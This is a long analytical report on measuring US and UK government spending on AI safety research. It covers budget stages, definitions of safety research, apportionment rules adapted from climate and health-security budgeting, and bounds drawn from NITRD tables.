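# Measuring government AI safety research budgets and attributing changes to specific events

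## What is being measured, and how public money is recorded

Government spending on AI safety research is public money for research meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Few governments publish a total for it, and the figures they do publish measure other things. For fiscal 2025, US agencies reported about $4.2 billion of AI research and development in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced AI models, received $10 million that year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

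The United States presumably spends between $10 million and $4.2 billion on AI safety research, a range too wide to be of much use. The $4.2 billion figure includes machine perception, medical AI and the Department of Agriculture's AI projects, and the agencies do not identify how much of it goes to safety. The $10 million figure excludes any safety research that other agencies fund, and it includes some standards work that would not count as research under a strict definition.

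Alignment research is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes studying how to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, but not testing whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, which is other safety research. US budget documents use neither term as a category. The closest they come is the National Science and Technology Council's reference to work on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", which means understanding what happens inside a model and keeping its behaviour under human direction. The council lists that work under security and resilience, next to defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, and gives no amount for it. People disagree about what should count as safety research.

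Two government bodies come up throughout this subject, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It studies what advanced AI can do and develops ways to reduce the risks, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and it tests the most powerful models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Both are small units inside large organisations. Legislators vote money to the large organisation, so finding out what the unit received requires tracing how that money was divided.

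### An American sum from request to payment

The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. CAISI's $10 million for that year shows how the stages work.

The president begins by sending Congress a nonbinding budget request. By law it is due in early February, eight months before the fiscal year starts. The request for fiscal 2026 reached Congress on 2 May 2025. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration asked for $325 million less for NIST than the agency had in 2025.

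An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and may name a sum for it, but supplies no money. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had already been funding the centre for three fiscal years. FedScoop wrote that the bill "provides $20 million for CAISI each year", but the bill would only authorise that funding, not supply it.

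The money comes from an appropriation, a law that gives an agency funds to commit within a stated period. House and Senate committees each write a version. For fiscal 2026, a House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million above the 2025 level according to MeriTalk. *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the Senate committee approved $1.6 billion on 17 July 2025. The final agreement of January 2026 gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $1.2 billion for scientific and technical research, according to Federal Budget IQ.

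CAISI appears one level below that, in report language, the committee text that accompanies an appropriations bill and sets out how agencies should use parts of a sum. The negotiators directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. The $55 million is a minimum and the $10 million a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI $7 million without departing from the text. Later accounts soon dropped this distinction. When U.S. House members (2026) wrote to the appropriators about the following year's budget, they described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, and by the summer FedScoop described CAISI as receiving it.

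Congress wrote into the act that the explanatory statement should govern the allocation of funds as a conference committee's statement would, according to the text in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for fiscal 2027 describes the process most clearly, though for a different bill. It treats every item with a dollar amount, in the act or in the accompanying reports, as a separate activity. Agencies must send an operating plan that covers each such activity within 45 days of enactment, and must explain any later proposal to move money. An operating plan of this kind turns "up to $10 million" into a specific amount. Much report language never reaches an operating plan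 because it names no sum. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses support for research on AI, quantum information and weather at three agencies in a single sentence, from which no budget figure can be derived.

The two remaining stages are the obligation, a legal commitment to pay that an agency makes when it signs a contract or awards a grant, and the outlay, which is the payment itself. If NIST signed a three-year research contract in September 2026, the whole obligation could fall in fiscal 2026 while the outlays continued into 2029. Under the fiscal 2026 financial services act, for instance, the House and Senate Appropriations Committees require each agency to report its obligations within 45 days of the end of every quarter. But those reports give totals for each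 appropriation, so a similar report from NIST would show one total for a $1.2 billion research account and would not list CAISI's share separately.

Congress can also let agencies spend appropriated money in later years, or take it back. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft for fiscal 2027 would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and let $102 million of it stay available until September 2028. Congress gave the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, $50 million in fiscal 2023 and the next year took back $100 million that it had appropriated earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). A series that counted only appropriations would overstate how much that fund had to spend.

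For fiscal 2026, the final agreement came about eight months after the request and three months into the fiscal year. Fiscal 2027 is running even later. Congress had passed none of its regular appropriations bills by 1 October 2026, and a stopgap law extended funding to 11 December, keeping military construction largely at the previous year's level (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). Negotiations were still deadlocked in late November, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). An AI incident in July 2026 could therefore have changed many minds in Congress by August without affecting any regular appropriation by the end of November.

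### A British sum from review to outturn

The British financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March. Every few years the Treasury conducts a spending review, which sets each department's budget for several years. Civil Service World reported that AISI's share of the DSIT settlement in the June 2025 review was £240 million.

Four months later, in its research plans of 30 October, DSIT (2025) divided the £240 million into £60 million for each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The same table gives AISI £66 million for 2025/26. Annual funding was therefore set to be 9 per cent lower than in 2025/26, before inflation, although the headline figure sounds like a large new commitment. DSIT was open about this in a footnote, where it described the money as enough to "maintain current operations".

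Parliament then votes the department's money in a Main Estimate and can revise it later in the year in a Supplementary Estimate. The outturn is what the department actually spent, which can differ from the plan for ordinary reasons. DSIT reserves the right to move money between years and away from programmes that underspend, and warns that its allocations are a guide and may not match outturn. UKRI, the main public funder of British research, gives nearly the same warning about its own budgets. The outturn for 2026/27 cannot be known until that year closes in March 2027, twenty-one months after the review that set the budget.

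Governments also add money between reviews. On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor announced an "additional £120 million" for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The effect on AISI's annual budget depends on how quickly the institute spends the money. Spending it all in one year would treble that year's budget from £60 million to £180 million. Spreading it evenly over the last three years of the review period would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

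### Why one programme has several correct figures

Published figures for NIST's fiscal 2026 budget include $830 million, $1.28 billion, $1.6 billion and $1.85 billion, and each is correct for its stage of the budget process. Figures for the whole Commerce Department also vary by stage. The Senate bill of July 2025 contained $10.9 billion for the department, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. The final figure was $11.132 billion, which the committee put at $2.4 billion above the president's request.

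Comparing figures from different stages of the budget process can mislead. The National Science and Technology Council's tables, for example, list final budget authority for 2024, enacted appropriations for 2025 and a request for 2026. The council notes that actual amounts in priority fields tend to exceed requests. A drop in 2026 may therefore result as much from the kind of figure used as from any decision about research.

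Different figures can also be correct depending on the scope and period they cover. One could quote $55 million for NIST's AI work or $10 million for CAISI alone, and either £240 million or £60 million for AISI. A budget memorandum published by the UK Parliament lists £40.5 million for the AI Frontiers programme, for which the government had announced £42 million. The difference comes from the Barnett formula, which adjusts funding for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland when spending in England changes. The programme had also been renamed from AI Exemplars, so a search for the old name in later budgets could miss it.

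A usable figure therefore needs to be labelled with its budget stage, the year or years it covers, the unit that gets the money, and the date of the source document. Without these labels, two honest analysts can disagree by a factor of four about the same institute's funding.

### Two questions, and how an error in one corrupts the other

The two main questions are how much governments spend on AI safety research and whether a particular event, such as a public warning, a demonstration or an accident, changed that amount.

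AISI's extra £120 million shows why people ask what caused a budget change. The Straits Times reported the funding alongside a run of security incidents involving AI models. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed it as something the trade association had asked for in its submission to the Treasury. The incidents and the request are both plausible explanations, and the amount alone is not enough to choose between them.

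Attributing a budget change to an event depends on how the budget is measured. Measured spending is true spending plus an error, so the measured change from one year to the next is the true change plus the change in the error. An error that stays the same every year cancels out, but if the error shifts just when the event happens, the analyst will mistake that shift for an effect of the event.

In a hypothetical case, a science ministry spends 20 million a year on a Reliable Software Programme, all of it on keeping AI systems from failing dangerously, and another 5 million on university grants for the same purpose. Early in 2026, an AI system causes a widely reported accident. In response, the minister renames the programme the AI Safety Programme but does not change its budget.

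| Millions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True spending | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total from a search for "AI safety" | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total from following the programme under both names | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The analyst who searches for the phrase concludes that the accident raised funding by 20 million, when it had no effect. The analyst who follows the programme under both names also gets the level of funding wrong, but because the count misses the same 5 million every year, it correctly shows no change after the accident. A consistent undercount is therefore less of a problem for attribution than a count whose error varies from year to year.

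The timing in the example is realistic. Ministers rename things when a subject becomes prominent, and warnings and accidents make subjects prominent, so errors caused by renaming tend to fall on the date under study. This has already happened with CAISI. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) described the $10 million for fiscal 2026 as money for a "new" centre. A month later, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) listed CAISI and the AI Safety Institute as two bodies with separate shares of the $55 million. They are one body under two names, and its funding had not changed in three years. An analyst who relied on either article would record an increase of $10 million in 2026 and look for the event that caused it. In Britain the same mistake would run in the opposite direction. AISI dropped the word "safety"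 from its name in 2025, so an analyst who searched for that word would conclude that its budget had disappeared.

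## Deciding which spending counts as AI safety research

Following a programme through its name changes is useful only after deciding that it counts as AI safety research. People who disagree about what counts mostly use one of three definitions, each of which includes everything in the one before it. The narrow definition covers alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and dangerous-capability evaluation, such as testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. The middle definition adds robustness (keeping an AI system reliable when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile) and security (protecting it from theft and tampering). The broad definition adds fairness, privacy and the assurance of physical systems, which means showing that a vehicle, drone or medical device containing AI is safe to use.

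The definition of safety makes a large difference to which papers count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, sorted AI conference papers into safety and ethics, counting robustness as safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified many of the same papers under a narrower definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva classified only 27 per cent as safety, 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. The two studies agreed much more on ethics papers, with an overlap of 81 per cent.

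### The argument over each boundary

Supporters of the narrow definition argue that very capable systems could cause harm on a scale that ordinary product failures cannot, up to the permanent loss of human control, and that the field exists to prevent this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Catastrophic Conception and find it in research agendas and mission statements across the field, though they reject it. Budget analysts also have a practical reason to favor the narrow definition. Prominent warnings about AI often concern loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, so if those warnings change spending, the change should appear in the narrow count.

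Even under a narrow definition, much of what counts as safety research is basic science about models, which a company might equally fund to build a better product. Silva found 2,182 safety papers that met the narrow definition at ten large conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 35 per cent were on interpretability, while only 28 papers dealt mainly with dangerous-capability evaluation, biological risk, deception by models or methods for controlling models. 37 per cent of the abstracts mentioned no harm of any kind.

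The field's history supports the middle definition. As Roytburg and Miller recount, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set the field's first technical agenda and listed five problems, including robustness to situations unlike the training data. The case for counting security is more direct. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons designs achieves little if a cleverly worded prompt makes it comply, or if a thief can copy the model and train the refusals away.

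Some researchers would still exclude security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. Applied strictly, that would also exclude tests of whether a model could help a terrorist. Even the narrow definition includes those tests, so this one is poorly suited to a budget count. The better objection to the middle definition is that much robustness research is ordinary engineering. Silva puts the robustness of single-purpose image models in a separate reliability class to avoid counting general gains in quality as safety.

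Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for the broad definition. They propose that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems. They argue that a good definition should explain why the recognised research programmes belong together and should help to reduce harm. In their view, theirs explains the grouping because work on bias, privacy and misinformation continues the same effort as work on alignment, and it would help to reduce harm because funders would weigh each kind of harm on its merits. To the complaint that such a definition includes everything, they reply that it excludes research on whether the use of AI to govern people is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on beneficial uses. Silva also criticises the narrow boundary, arguing that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends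 on who is harmed rather than how severely. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities, although researchers have documented racial harm from AI in health care and elsewhere.

These are serious arguments about how a field should organise itself, but they carry less weight when the question is whether a government responded to a warning about loss of control, because a vehicle-testing programme can raise a broad total. The broad definition also makes the total depend more on what counts as AI. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) observed in *Measurement in AI Policy* that the definition of AI affects estimates of public investment in it. With physical systems, for example, one ministry may classify an autopilot as AI and another may classify it as control engineering.

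The definition of AI safety research affects the measured growth rate as well as the total. In Silva's data, safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, roughly a thirteenfold increase, while ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. The combined share rose from about 5 per cent to about 12 per cent, less than a 2.5-fold increase. These figures count papers rather than spending, but combining a small, fast-growing budget category with a large, stable one would lower the measured growth rate in the same way.

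### Three rules for mixed programmes

A definition of AI safety research determines which subjects count, but many programmes combine safety research with other work. For example, a hypothetical $10 million robotics grant might include $3 million for work on preventing dangerous failures.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, the analyst counts a programme in full if any of its work qualifies, so this grant adds $10 million. The rule is quick to apply but overstates spending badly, because one paragraph about safety in an application is enough to count the whole grant. Under a primary-purpose rule, the analyst counts a programme only if safety is the main aim stated in its documents. This grant's main aim is better robots, so it adds nothing, and the total omits $3 million of real safety work. Under an apportionment rule, the analyst counts a fraction of a mixed programme as safety spending, called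 the apportionment share. If the grant's own budget gives the split, the share is 30 per cent. Usually the budget gives no split, and the analyst uses a standard fraction such as 40 per cent.

The table applies the definitions and one set of shares to an invented portfolio of $100 million. For simplicity, each line contains only one kind of work. The last column counts subjects within the narrow definition at 100 per cent and subjects that only the broad definition covers at 40 per cent. Work outside the broad definition would count at 0 per cent, but this portfolio has none.

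| $ million | Budget | Narrow | Middle | Broad | 100/40/0 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model evaluation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Robustness | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Fairness | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Physical-system assurance | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| **Total** | **100** | **25** | **50** | **100** | **55** |

The $55 million total depends mostly on the decision to count 40 per cent of the partly relevant lines. If *s* is the share counted, the total in millions of dollars is 25 + 75*s*. A share of 20 per cent gives $40 million and a share of 60 per cent gives $70 million, and the portfolio provides no basis for choosing between them.

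Suppose next year the government halves frontier evaluation to $5 million and raises physical-system assurance to $50 million. The narrow count falls by 20 per cent and the middle count by 10 per cent, while the broad count rises by 15 per cent and the apportioned count by about 5 per cent. An analyst who had published only one of these columns could report a cut or an increase, depending on which one, and might then look for an event to explain it.

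### Climate spending and the trouble with 40 per cent

The 100/40/0 scale comes from climate budgeting, where governments have argued for more than twenty years about how to count money that serves several purposes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects data on aid to poorer countries, and since about 1999 its members have tagged projects with "Rio markers", named after the environmental conventions agreed in Rio de Janeiro. Under the OECD's definitions, a project scores 2 if a climate objective is fundamental to its design, 1 if its documents state the objective but it is not the main reason for the project, and 0 if the project does not target the objective.

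The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) tells officials to score the stated purpose at the time of funding and disregard side effects. In its example, a health programme that prepares hospitals for more mosquito-borne disease because the climate is changing gets the climate adaptation marker, but one that treats the same diseases without reference to climate does not, even though the clinics might look identical. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* points out that requiring an explicit statement of purpose excludes projects that merely took some care to limit their damage.

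The OECD calls the markers "descriptive rather than quantitative". They show how many projects have a climate aim but don't include percentages. Governments still needed amounts, and in a 2022 survey, 18 of 23 respondents based the climate-finance figures they submit on the markers, according to Development Initiatives.

The European Commission applied the idea to the whole EU budget by giving each programme or project a coefficient of 100, 40 or 0 per cent. It reported €216 billion of climate spending for 2014–2020, or 20.1 per cent of the budget, just over its 20 per cent target. The European Court of Auditors found in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that this figure was at least €72 billion too high, and put the true share at around 13 per cent. The auditors used the Commission's scale and changed only the coefficients, so a third of the reported total depended on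 who assigned them.

The largest errors came from agriculture. The Commission calculated one item of €17.5 billion by taking 20 per cent of a huge farm-payments budget and counting 40 per cent of that, or 8 per cent of the budget. The 20 per cent represented the penalty that farmers could face for breaking certain environmental rules. The auditors found that actual penalties were far lower and judged the climate contribution negligible. Counting a small share of a very large budget could inflate an AI safety total in the same way. One per cent of the $4.2 billion that US agencies reported for AI research in fiscal 2025 would be $42 million, more than four times what CAISI received.

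Inconsistency also made the figures less reliable. Rail projects received a coefficient of 100 per cent under one EU fund and 40 per cent under two others. In the EU's research programme, ten aviation projects with similar descriptions and objectives received different coefficients, and the auditors considered the coefficients unreasonable for nine of the 24 research projects they examined. The Commission also combined planned, committed and spent amounts in the same total.

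The auditors' own figure is open to challenge. They call their estimates indicative, and they partly used a different test from the markers, looking for evidence that spending had helped the climate when the markers record only its purpose. An analyst of AI safety research has little choice but to classify by purpose, because nobody can know in the year of an award whether an interpretability project will prevent harm. Even after an apportionment share is applied, the count therefore measures spending intended to improve safety, not how much safety improved.

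### Health security and the separate column

American analysts of health-security spending found a way to handle programmes with several aims without making up a percentage for how much of each to count. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has tallied the federal budget yearly since the early 2000s, and announced the fourteenth edition in *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs*. The series began as a count of spending on civilian biodefence, or protection against biological attack, but its analysts soon encountered programmes that also served other aims. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) lists some of these aims, from stockpiling drugs and preventing the spread of weapons to helping local hospitals through disasters and epidemics. For example, a grant that trains hospital staff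 for mass casualties is useful after both an anthrax attack and a hurricane.

The analysts counted such programmes at their full value but reported them separately from programmes with biodefence as their only goal. Later editions sorted the money into five groups, including one for programmes covering multiple hazards and general preparedness. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) gives an estimated total of $14.24 billion for fiscal 2018. Readers can leave out the mixed groups if they think only dedicated programmes should count, or include whatever share of them they choose.

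Spending that serves several purposes is often the larger part of the total. ASPR (2026), the federal agency that prepares for medical emergencies, estimated that work against multiple or unspecified threats, together with emerging infectious diseases, made up about 65 per cent of the five-year funding need in its plan. A count restricted to single named threats would have missed most of the effort because the planners preferred flexible technologies.

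Applied to the invented portfolio, this method gives $25 million of dedicated spending and $75 million of mixed or adjacent spending. Reporting both amounts is more honest than reporting a single figure of $55 million. The health-security series also shows that such a count needs maintenance. Its analysts added programmes and moved others between categories over the years, so totals from different editions may not match. They recalculated earlier years in each new edition, so years within the same edition can be compared safely.

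### Relabelling in both directions

Work can stop being labelled "safety" while continuing much as before. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the institute's new focus would be serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start.

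By that account, the new name described the existing work more exactly. The one addition was a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The team studies misuse that causes grave harm, but its work fits poorly under dangerous-capability evaluation as the narrow definition uses the term. An analyst has to decide where the team belongs from the description of its work, because the renaming doesn't settle the question.

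CAISI dropped the word "safety" from its name in the same year. In a 2024 statement that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, it described its purpose as advancing the understanding and mitigation of risks from advanced AI. The new name suggests an agency for industrial standards, though CAISI still tests advanced models. An analyst who adds "security" to a search for "AI safety" finds the British institute but not the American one, and also picks up many ordinary cybersecurity programmes.

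Relabelling also happens in the other direction, when existing work is given a label that has become valuable. In the clearest documented case, again European, the Commission rescored transport and energy projects it had already funded, using newer and more generous coefficients. The European Court of Auditors found that this raised their reported climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion, with no additional money going to the projects. A science ministry under pressure to act on AI risk could quickly do the same with its robustness and vehicle-testing grants.

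An analyst can guard against both problems by classifying work from its description and ignoring its title, setting the definitions before looking at the totals, and reclassifying every earlier year whenever a definition changes.

### A coding rule for two readers

The rule below draws on the climate markers, the health-security columns and Silva's scope rules for borderline papers. Two readers apply it separately to each award, or to the smallest budget line with its own amount.

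1. Read the document that justified the money, such as the award abstract or programme description. Ignore the programme's name and any press release.
2. Check whether the text states an aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, or describes alignment, interpretability or dangerous-capability work. If it does neither, record 0 and stop.
3. Assign one tier: narrow, middle or broad. Research into how models work internally is narrow, while explanations for people affected by a decision are broad. Attacks that extract private data from a model are middle, and methods for training on private data are broad. Work to certify a particular machine is broad even if it involves robustness tests. If an award spans tiers, use the tier with the most money, or the broader tier if the text gives no split.
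4. Record whether the safety work is the primary goal, an equal goal or a side note. Exclude side notes.
5. Enter the full amount, under "dedicated" for a primary goal and "mixed" for an equal one. Calculate shares afterwards, if at all, and publish the percentage used.

Two readers might disagree about how to classify a $6 million award to help crop-spraying drones recognise people in a field. One might call it robustness, since the difficulty lies in recognising people in unusual light, while the other might call it physical-system assurance. If the award pays for certifying a particular drone, it goes in the broad tier under step 3; if it pays for a general image-recognition method, it belongs in the middle tier. The abstract may not make clear which of these the award funds, in which case the readers have good reason to disagree.

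Step 4 needs particular care. A similar three-point score in Silva's study removed 31 per cent of the papers that an initial screening had classed as safety, and it was the study's least reliable label. Two language models, which analysts can also use to read grant awards, agreed on 85 per cent of papers about whether the concern was more than a side note. But most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by chance alone.

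Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Silva's kappa was 0.46, conventionally called "moderate", which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 72 per cent of papers. Kappa can fall sharply when one answer dominates, even if readers rarely disagree. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that avoids this problem, and was 0.79 on the same data. Safety awards will be rare in most research budgets, so most answers will be "no" and the two measures will often diverge. An analyst should report both, along with the raw percentage, separately for steps 2, 3 and 4.

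The readers should then settle their disagreements and record how they did so. Silva had one author judge every case in which the models differed. Reviewing only disagreements misses mistakes that both readers made, so a third person should also check a random sample of the awards on which the readers agreed.

Two readers can agree on most awards and still produce very different totals. If they differ on 8 awards out of 100, they have agreed 92 per cent of the time, but if one of the eight is a $20 million research centre, their totals may be $20 million apart. The published table should therefore include each reader's total for every year, beside the total they settled on. If one reader's figures rise after an event and the other's fall, the coding is too uncertain to show that the budget changed.

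## Finding safety research in United States federal budgets

The closest thing to a federal total for AI research is a crosscut, a table that gathers spending on one subject from many agencies' budgets. It comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which Congress launched in 1991 to coordinate computing research. Agencies in the programme report their spending in 12 subject categories, called programme component areas, one of which is AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (May 2026) has the latest figures.

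Agencies use the AI component area to report programmes that are mainly about AI, which NITRD calls "core AI". A programme with another main subject, such as robotics, stays in its own area, and a separate table estimates how much of it is AI research. NITRD calls this AI research "AI crosscut".

| $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI component area | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
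| AI work inside other areas | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| **Total** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |

Adding the two rows doesn't count any money twice, because the second excludes everything in the AI component area. But the second row is much less reliable. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) accounted for 59 per cent of it in 2024, and seems to have calculated its figures by applying fixed percentages. For example, NIH counted 40.3 per cent of its spending on large-scale data analysis as AI in all three years, even though it proposed to cut that spending by 39 per cent in 2026.

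In the previous set of tables, the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), NIH counted 30.5 per cent of the same category as AI, again in every year. The higher percentage in the later edition added about $130 million to the AI total for fiscal 2024, although spending in the category hardly changed. An analyst who combined figures from the two editions would record that increase as growth in AI research.

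Agencies also move work between the two rows. ARPA-H, which funds high-risk health research, requested $62.7 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and put all of it in the AI component area. The National Science and Technology Council's 2026 tables list nothing for ARPA-H in that area for 2025 and $158.2 million of AI work elsewhere. Anyone following only the AI component area would think the agency had stopped funding AI.

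Neither row lists safety separately. The tables divide money by agency and by component area, not by the council's six focus areas within AI, so its entry on interpretability, controllability and steerability has no dollar figure. Some safety research also falls outside the AI component area. For instance, the council puts "assured autonomy" under networked physical systems and lists secure and resilient AI under cybersecurity as well as under AI.

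### A lower and an upper bound

Researchers can still set lower and upper bounds on the safety share. The lower bound is the sum of items that clearly qualify as safety research and have their own amounts. The upper bound is the total reported by the agencies that do such research, assuming all of it might be safety research.

For fiscal 2025, the lower bound is the $10 million that CAISI received, and even that includes some standards work. Other candidates appear in the National Science and Technology Council's 2024 edition, which explained each agency's large budget changes. The best candidate is at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The NNSA wanted $30 million more for computing infrastructure to test commercial and open-source AI systems by simulated attack and defence. The tests would cover risks to critical infrastructure,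 physical security and export controls, among others.

The $30 million appears to be for dangerous-capability evaluation, but it was a request. NNSA's spending in the AI component area was later listed as $60.0 million for 2024 and an estimated $79.9 million for 2025, a rise of $19.9 million. Perhaps Congress provided less than NNSA requested, or NNSA started the work early, or it cut something else to make room. We can't tell which from the tables, so the lower bound excludes the $30 million.

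The remaining candidate budget requests mix safety with other work. The Department of Homeland Security asked for $16 million more for a group of projects that included AI security and assurance, general software assurance and data privacy. The Department of Energy asked for $28.8 million more for "trustworthy AI", privacy technology, AI for scientific computing and graduate fellowships. Neither request broke the increase down by topic.

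The word "trustworthy" is a poor guide to whether a budget item funds safety research. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) lists an institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography, which aims to improve the prediction of atmospheric and ocean events. Under the narrow definition of safety research, this is a weather project, though its methods may well be trustworthy.

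The upper bound should include agencies with named safety work and agencies that are hard to rule out, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of university computer science. The table uses the 2025 estimates. It lists the Defense Department under its newer name, the Department of War, and the department's research agency, DARPA, reports separately.

| $ million, fiscal 2025 | AI component area | AI work inside other areas |
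|---|---|---|
| NIST | 47.1 | 8.4 |
| NSF | 549.4 | 340.7 |
| DARPA | 323.9 | none reported |
| Rest of the Department of War | 429.9 | 100.7 |
| Department of Energy, except NNSA | 401.1 | 159.1 |
| NNSA | 79.9 | 5.6 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 9.6 | 32.0 |
| **Total** | **1,840.9** | **646.5** |

The first column alone gives an upper bound of $1.84 billion, but this may be too low because some security research on AI clearly falls outside the AI component area. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence* describes, under software quality, a project to find hidden sabotage in AI models. Including the second column raises the bound to about $2.49 billion.

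Even that figure applies only to the narrow and middle definitions. The broad definition counts checking that a medical device containing AI is safe as safety research, which brings in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), NIH and veterans' hospitals. This raises the upper bound most of the way back to $4.2 billion.

On the narrower definitions, the published figures put federal AI safety research between $10 million and $2.5 billion in fiscal 2025. This range is narrower than the gap between CAISI's budget and all federal AI research, but still too wide for most purposes. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from five large budgets: NSF, Energy, the two defence rows, and NIH-style health research, if it counts at all. Individual award records can narrow the uncertainty for NSF.

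The bounds are also looser than they could be because the council now publishes less detail. In the 2024 edition, the Department of Energy's offices for energy efficiency, fossil fuels and nuclear power accounted for $87.9 million of the department's $157.7 million in the AI component area for fiscal 2024. An analyst could exclude those offices and cut the department's total by more than half. The 2026 edition lists the department on one line, without separating its offices. It also replaces the agency-by-agency explanations with a single general paragraph, so there are no new named items to count toward the lower bound.

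### NIST as a worked case

The method works better on a single small agency. NIST reported $41.6 million in the AI component area for 2024 and $47.1 million for 2025, and the president proposed $47.8 million for 2026. CAISI had $10 million in each of those years. If NIST includes CAISI in these figures, as seems likely, safety research made up between 21 and 100 per cent of the 2025 amount.

The other $37.1 million pays for NIST's remaining AI work, some of which would probably qualify. U.S. House members who urged appropriators to fund NIST's AI programmes for fiscal 2027 listed interpretability and testing among those programmes. Before adding any of that money to the lower bound, an analyst would need project descriptions that give dollar amounts.

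NIST's 21 per cent is not a sound basis for estimating safety research at the other agencies. Applying it to them would give $391 million, but NIST houses the one federal centre set up to test advanced models, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion at the Department of Energy. The percentage is also only a lower bound for NIST itself.

The NIST figures are more useful for tracking change. CAISI's budget was flat, so the $5.5 million increase between 2024 and 2025 came from NIST's other AI work. Part of the increase may be reclassified work, since the AI work that NIST reported in other component areas fell by $2.2 million in the same year, to $8.4 million.

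### Three false changes in the NITRD tables

The 2026 tables list $2,357.4 million in enacted appropriations for the AI component area in 2025 and a request for $1,834.0 million in 2026. The second figure is 22 per cent lower, but the National Science and Technology Council warns that requests tend to be lower than enacted appropriations.

It is fairer to compare one year's request with another's. The 2026 request was 6 per cent lower than the 2025 request of $1,954.5 million. Nearly half of that drop was at ARPA-H, which had moved most of its AI work to other component areas.

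The 2026 column was also out of date when the council published it in May 2026, four months after Congress had passed the year's appropriations. The president had proposed to cut NSF's computing research by 57 per cent, but the Senate Appropriations Committee says that Congress kept NSF's main research account level at $7.18 billion. NSF could still have moved money away from computing, but a flat account makes a cut that large much less likely.

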